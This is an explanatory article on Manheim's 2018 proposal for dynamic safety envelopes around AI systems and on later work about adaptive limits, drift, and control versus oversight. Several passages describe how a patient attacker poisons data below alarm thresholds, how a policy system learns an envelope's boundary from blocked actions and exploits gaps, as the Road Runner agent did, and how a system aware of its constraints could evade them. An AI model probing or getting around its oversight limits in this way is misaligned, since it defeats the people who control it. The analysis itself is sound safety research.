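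This reply does not cover the choice of what to measure. If poisoned posts differ in wording but leave the number of flags unchanged, a monitor that counts flags will miss them. Somebody has to guess in advance which statistics an attack would change. Manheim also hopes that people and software together can learn to approximate a safe envelope, which requires far more than noticing a change. In 2025, Manheim and Aidan Homewood stressed that oversight depends on being able to detect failures, and that reviewers who lack the necessary understanding cannot make up for it with further review.

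Harm may also occur before detection and review are complete. A faster system triggers the alarm sooner, but it takes just as many actions first. Xie and colleagues give an example with a delay of 60 observations, which is two months for daily data and one second at 60 observations a second. If every observation corresponds to an action, the system takes 60 actions in either case. In simulations in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a one-legged robot with gradually corrupted sensor readings often fell over before any detector responded.

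An operator can reduce this harm by limiting what the system may do before review. For example, a social network can restore accounts that its filter banned by mistake, and a cap on bans per hour would limit how many people have to wait for that. But review cannot undo a missile strike on an airliner. The proposal therefore suits systems whose individual errors are small or reversible. A review that takes days is tolerable only if the system can safely pause or run under tighter limits in the meantime.

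A patient attacker can try to stay below the alarm level. In the invented example, someone who added five flags an hour could continue for nearly four weeks on average before the alarm sounded, long enough to add more than 3,000 poisoned examples. If the operator keeps updating the "normal" level from recent data, the attacker can also gradually raise that level.

One defence is to compare new data with an old, fixed baseline as well as with recent data. Another is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an industrial attack detector that followed this rule in *Can't Boil This Frog*, and it resisted poisoning in all ten attacks they tried. The rule offers less protection when a small amount of poison is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents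 could plant a hidden trigger in language models of every size they tested. NIST notes that removing suspect data is less effective against such stealthy attacks. A gradual attack is therefore a serious problem for Manheim's example.

The policy system may discover the envelope even if it is hidden, because each blocked action reveals part of the boundary. The agent in Road Runner found a gap in the learned limit by trial and error, without being given a description of it. An operator could leave blocked actions out of the policy system's training data, but the system might still learn from the actions that succeed.

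Whether the system has information about the boundary matters less if the boundary is in the right place. For example, giving a self-driving car its exact minimum following distance creates no danger. But a dynamic envelope only approximates what is safe, so it will allow some harmful actions, and a system that searches for high rewards may find them. Human reviewers can close such a gap after someone notices it.

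Limits on each agent may still fail to make a group safe. In Manheim's toy model of accidental steering, a limit of 4 per agent would keep two agents below the catastrophic threshold, but not three. This is also an argument for his governance proposal, because a regulator who could see all the agents could lower the limit to 3 when the third arrived. No single operator could do that, and a fixed limit would not allow it. But the regulator would have to know roughly where the threshold lay and act before the agents reached it.

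Manheim called the envelope "essentially a stop-gap measure" that could make systems marginally safer, and a middle ground between confining AI to provably safe domains and deploying it on the assumption that nothing will go wrong. He said it would not scale to human-level or superhuman general intelligence, because a system aware of its constraints could devise policies for avoiding them. Slower human review would then be a weakness, since the system could look for new gaps faster than people could close them.

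### Earlier systems with moving limits

Manheim wrote that he knew of no system of this class, although control engineers had already built something close to it. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) put a safety envelope around an arbitrary learning controller and used data to revise it during operation. They started with an approximate model of how a machine moves and an estimate of how wrong that model might be. From these they calculated the states in which the machine could still avoid failure, even if the model was as wrong as estimated. The learning controller could act freely inside this region, but at the edge a safe action replaced its choice.

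New measurements refine the estimate, so the region can grow if the initial assumptions were too cautious. If the measurements contradict the model, the safe action takes over before the machine enters conditions where the guarantee may fail. Fisac and colleagues tested this on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan, which the model did not include, the check on the guarantees made the quadrotor retreat from the disturbed air. It could hit the ground without this check.

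This envelope changes during operation and responds to unfamiliar conditions, but no person reviews the changes. It also needs an approximate model of the machine's motion, and a propaganda filter has no comparable equations. The calculations become very demanding as the number of variables grows.

The share-price bands have slow human review and need no model of the market, but they move by a fixed formula and can halt trading even when nothing unusual caused the price to move. The Blocker built by Saunders and colleagues learned its limit from human judgements, but the limit stayed fixed after the person left.

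Manheim's statement is therefore defensible only for the full combination, in which people revise the limits on a poorly understood system when a monitor reports a change. He had not built such a system either, and he asked readers to suggest domains where someone might try the approach, even in a toy model.

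## Reception and later work, 2018 to 2026

Manheim's request for feedback drew little response on LessWrong. GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative website for reading the forum, lists his 23 November post with 10 points from votes and two comments. His next post, *Values Weren't Complex, Once*, appeared two days later and received 36 points and 13 comments. Votes only measure what the forum's readers found interesting, and several posts that week dealt with aligning far more capable AI, which Manheim had excluded from his proposal.

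Three days after the post appeared, a weekly digest of alignment research summarised several other LessWrong posts, but not Manheim's. In December, a review of the year's AI safety research for donors listed more than a hundred works. It included Manheim's paper with Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it, but not the envelopes paper. The reviewer was mainly interested in the safety of general AI and expected private companies to make self-driving cars safe without outside help, so the review was unlikely to include a stop-gap modelled on car safety.

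### Limits that adapt to the situation

Safety engineers were already working on limits that change during operation. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany for software-controlled machines such as cars and farm equipment. The paper does not cite Manheim. Schneider had co-written a conference paper on "dynamic safety management" in September 2018, two months before Manheim posted his.

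They aim to avoid designing every limit for the worst case. In an automatic loop, software monitors the surroundings and the machine's own condition, estimates how dangerous the situation is and how well the machine can currently cope, and adjusts the safety settings.

Schneider and colleagues give RSS as one example. Engineers normally fix its parameters during development, but dynamic risk management could adjust them as conditions change. The paper notes that human drivers often break the RSS rules in ordinary traffic, so a car that obeys them may drive too cautiously without necessarily being safer. In the earlier example of two cars at 108 km/h, a car with fixed settings for wet roads would always keep a gap of 100 m, while an adaptive car could reduce the gap to 79 m on dry roads.

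The shorter gap is safe only if the car judges the road correctly. Adaptive limits therefore depend on perception in a way that worst-case limits do not, and perception is where these machines rely most on machine learning. Schneider and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty of each perception result and widening the safety margins when it is high. One method is to compare incoming data statistically with the training data, which resembles Manheim's use of change-point detection. They also want a simple, conventionally engineered safety mechanism as a last line of defence, because nobody can yet give strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended.

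The Fraunhofer approach also covers machines from different makers. A baler can take over the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, but the baler's manufacturer does not know how reliable a particular tractor's controls are. Each machine therefore has a conditional certificate, which guarantees certain safety properties if other machines and the surroundings meet stated requirements. Experts check the argument behind each certificate in advance. When a farmer connects the machines, software determines which guarantees hold for the tractor and any extra sensors, uses them to determine what the baler can guarantee, and can then set a suitable maximum speed.

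Here people do their work before operation starts, and the software chooses among the variants they foresaw. This is faster than Manheim's human review, but it doesn't help with a propaganda tactic that nobody thought of. The Fraunhofer engineers share his doubts about relying on people in real time. Some self-driving cars let the driver look away but require them to take over on request. Schneider and colleagues note that a driver may need more time to regain awareness of the situation than the car's sensors can provide. They consider it a "cleaner concept" to take the driver out of the loop completely.

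Their article is mostly a plan. The group had worked on conditional certificates for more than ten years and had built a proof-of-concept risk monitor, which uses a network of probabilities to infer how weather, road layout and other road users affect the danger. But they report no test of the complete loop and write that its integration is "still just at the beginning".

### The risk of gradual loosening

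People who can revise a limit may loosen it too far. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call one form of this "practical drift". Operators relax a safety measure slightly to improve performance, and when nothing goes wrong, they relax another. The system appears safe while its risk rises above the level the authorities approved.

Denney and Pai, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, illustrate this with an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller keeps it near the centreline. Several barriers are meant to prevent a steering error from taking the aircraft off the side of the runway, including a runtime monitor, backups for the controller and the neural network, and emergency braking. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, operators might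 allow the aircraft to stray further from the centreline, or wait longer before disengaging the neural network, so that more aircraft can use the runway. Each change is reasonable by itself, and none is an attempt to evade the rules.

The absence of accidents is weak evidence that the changes were safe. Denney and Pai use an illustrative target of at most one overrun per million taxi operations. If looser limits tripled the risk to three per million, an airport would still have a 74 per cent chance of no overruns in 100,000 operations, compared with 90 per cent at the approved level.

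Their remedy is to attach measurable indicators to each barrier as well as to the final accident. An indicator combines a quantity, a threshold and a period of exposure, such as no more than $y$ failed disengagements of the neural network in $n$ taxi operations. A single barrier fails more often than all the barriers fail at once, so its failures give earlier warning. The operator can then revise the estimate of overall risk and compare it with the approved level.

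Separate allowances for different operating conditions can add up to more than the overall safety target. In one of their examples, the target is one overrun per million taxi operations, and conditions that account for 10 per cent of operations have an allowance of one per 100,000. A million operations include 100,000 under those conditions, so this allowance alone uses up the target. Ten such sets of conditions would together permit ten times as many overruns as intended. The limits on single agents in Manheim's toy model can add up to too much in the same way.

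Denney and Pai prefer a safety argument that always allows for the worst credible outcome. They warn that approaches such as dynamic risk management, which trade safety against performance in each situation, may create the conditions for drift. The warning also applies to the reviewers in Manheim's proposal. He worried about a clever system finding its way around the limits, but limits can also drift when well-meaning people loosen them after each uneventful month. A reviewer would need to compare every proposed change with the original level of risk, because comparing it with last month's limits would miss the accumulated effect.

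### Control and oversight in Manheim's 2025 paper

In 2025 Manheim and Homewood returned to the question of how people can supervise automated systems, arguing that policymakers and researchers often confuse control with oversight. They defined control as preventing failures before or during operation, through technical limits or people who work with the system. They defined oversight as either a management and policy function or a review of what the system has already done. Oversight can detect and correct failures, or give firms a reason to avoid them.

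Some oversight is preventive, but only in combination with control. For example, testers who attack a system before its release may find a dangerous fault, but they prevent nothing until someone fixes it. Likewise, in anomaly detection, people take no part in routine operation and receive an alert when something unusual happens, but they then need some means of intervening.

The distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as an automated line under separate oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, as long as the documentation is clear about it. They treat an external constraint on a system's output as control built into the wider system in advance, and any later change to that constraint as a modification "triggered by a governance or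 oversight decision".

That nearly describes the 2018 proposal. In these terms, a dynamic safety envelope is a form of control that people revise through oversight. Manheim and Homewood don't make the connection, and their reference list includes three other works by Manheim but not the 2018 paper. The following table matches each part of the proposal to its nearest category.

| Part of the 2018 proposal | Nearest category in 2025 | What it needs | How it can fail |
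|---|---|---|---|
| Limits currently in force | Technical control | A fully specified environment and enough observations | Gaps in the specification; adversaries who bypass it |
| Software that detects changes | Anomaly detection | Reliable instruments and a control to apply after the alarm | Late detection; irreversible harm |
| People who revise the limits | "Human above the loop" | Continuous monitoring and a clear definition of failure | Slow response; institutional inertia |
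| A regulator who sets the limits | External oversight | Arrangements made in advance and early knowledge of risks | Late detection; irreversible harm |

The match is weakest for the regulator, because Manheim and Homewood mainly have in mind reviews and legal liability after a failure. "Human above the loop" fits better. Their examples are systems that refer harder cases to more senior people and systems whose autonomy varies with circumstances. They consider the method suitable for mistakes that someone can quickly correct, and a wrongly banned account is such a mistake.

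The difficulty in the first row is more serious. Manheim and Homewood say that designing controls to limit failures is impossible if the context changes or nothing constrains the system's scope of action, but Manheim had proposed the dynamic envelope specifically for changing contexts. The two positions are compatible if each set of limits only has to work until the next revision, but then nothing guarantees safety after conditions change and before people respond.

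How long that interval can safely last depends on the speed of the harm. Manheim and Homewood identify a speed mismatch as a common cause of failure: harm occurs before the control system can react or, where people are involved, before they can understand the problem and act. If detection counts as a separate step, human review can prevent a harm only when

$$t_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

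In the invented case of the propaganda filter, the alarm sounded in the fourth hour after flags jumped from 100 to 125 an hour. If people then need a day to investigate and respond, the filter will have flagged 700 more accounts than usual over the 28 hours. The poisoned posts could also have damaged the filter, depending on how often it retrains. A filter that retrains weekly will probably not have trained on them yet, but one that retrains hourly will have done so 28 times. Manheim suggests excluding suspect data as soon as the alarm sounds, which would reduce those 28 retrainings on poisoned posts to about four. Much of the protection therefore comes from the automatic response, and people mainly decide what happens afterwards.

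He also suggested that the system could stop and wait for a person. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions, on the assumption that someone on board will notice. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries, nobody may be inside, in which case the same mechanism would not work. They recommend reassessing how a system is supervised whenever its use changes, which goes beyond the 2018 paper's concern with unusual data.

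They also suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when no better one exists. If supervision covers 90 per cent of a filter's activity, detects half the attacks there and fixes 90 per cent of those it detects, it deals with about 40 per cent of all attacks. Perfect detection would raise that figure to 81 per cent, but perfect remediation only to 45. An operator of a dynamic envelope might therefore gain far more from a better detector than from better reviewers, although the detection rate is hard to measure when some attacks go unnoticed.

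Manheim and Homewood are much less hopeful about the most advanced AI. They warn of "unknown unknown" risks, which developers cannot identify in advance and so cannot design supervision for. They doubt that control or oversight is a viable way to reduce risk for many of the autonomous systems developers now propose. They are hopeful about "limited and well-understood systems". The 2018 proposal's main example, a propaganda filter that learns from live data, is limited but not well understood, so it falls between the two groups.
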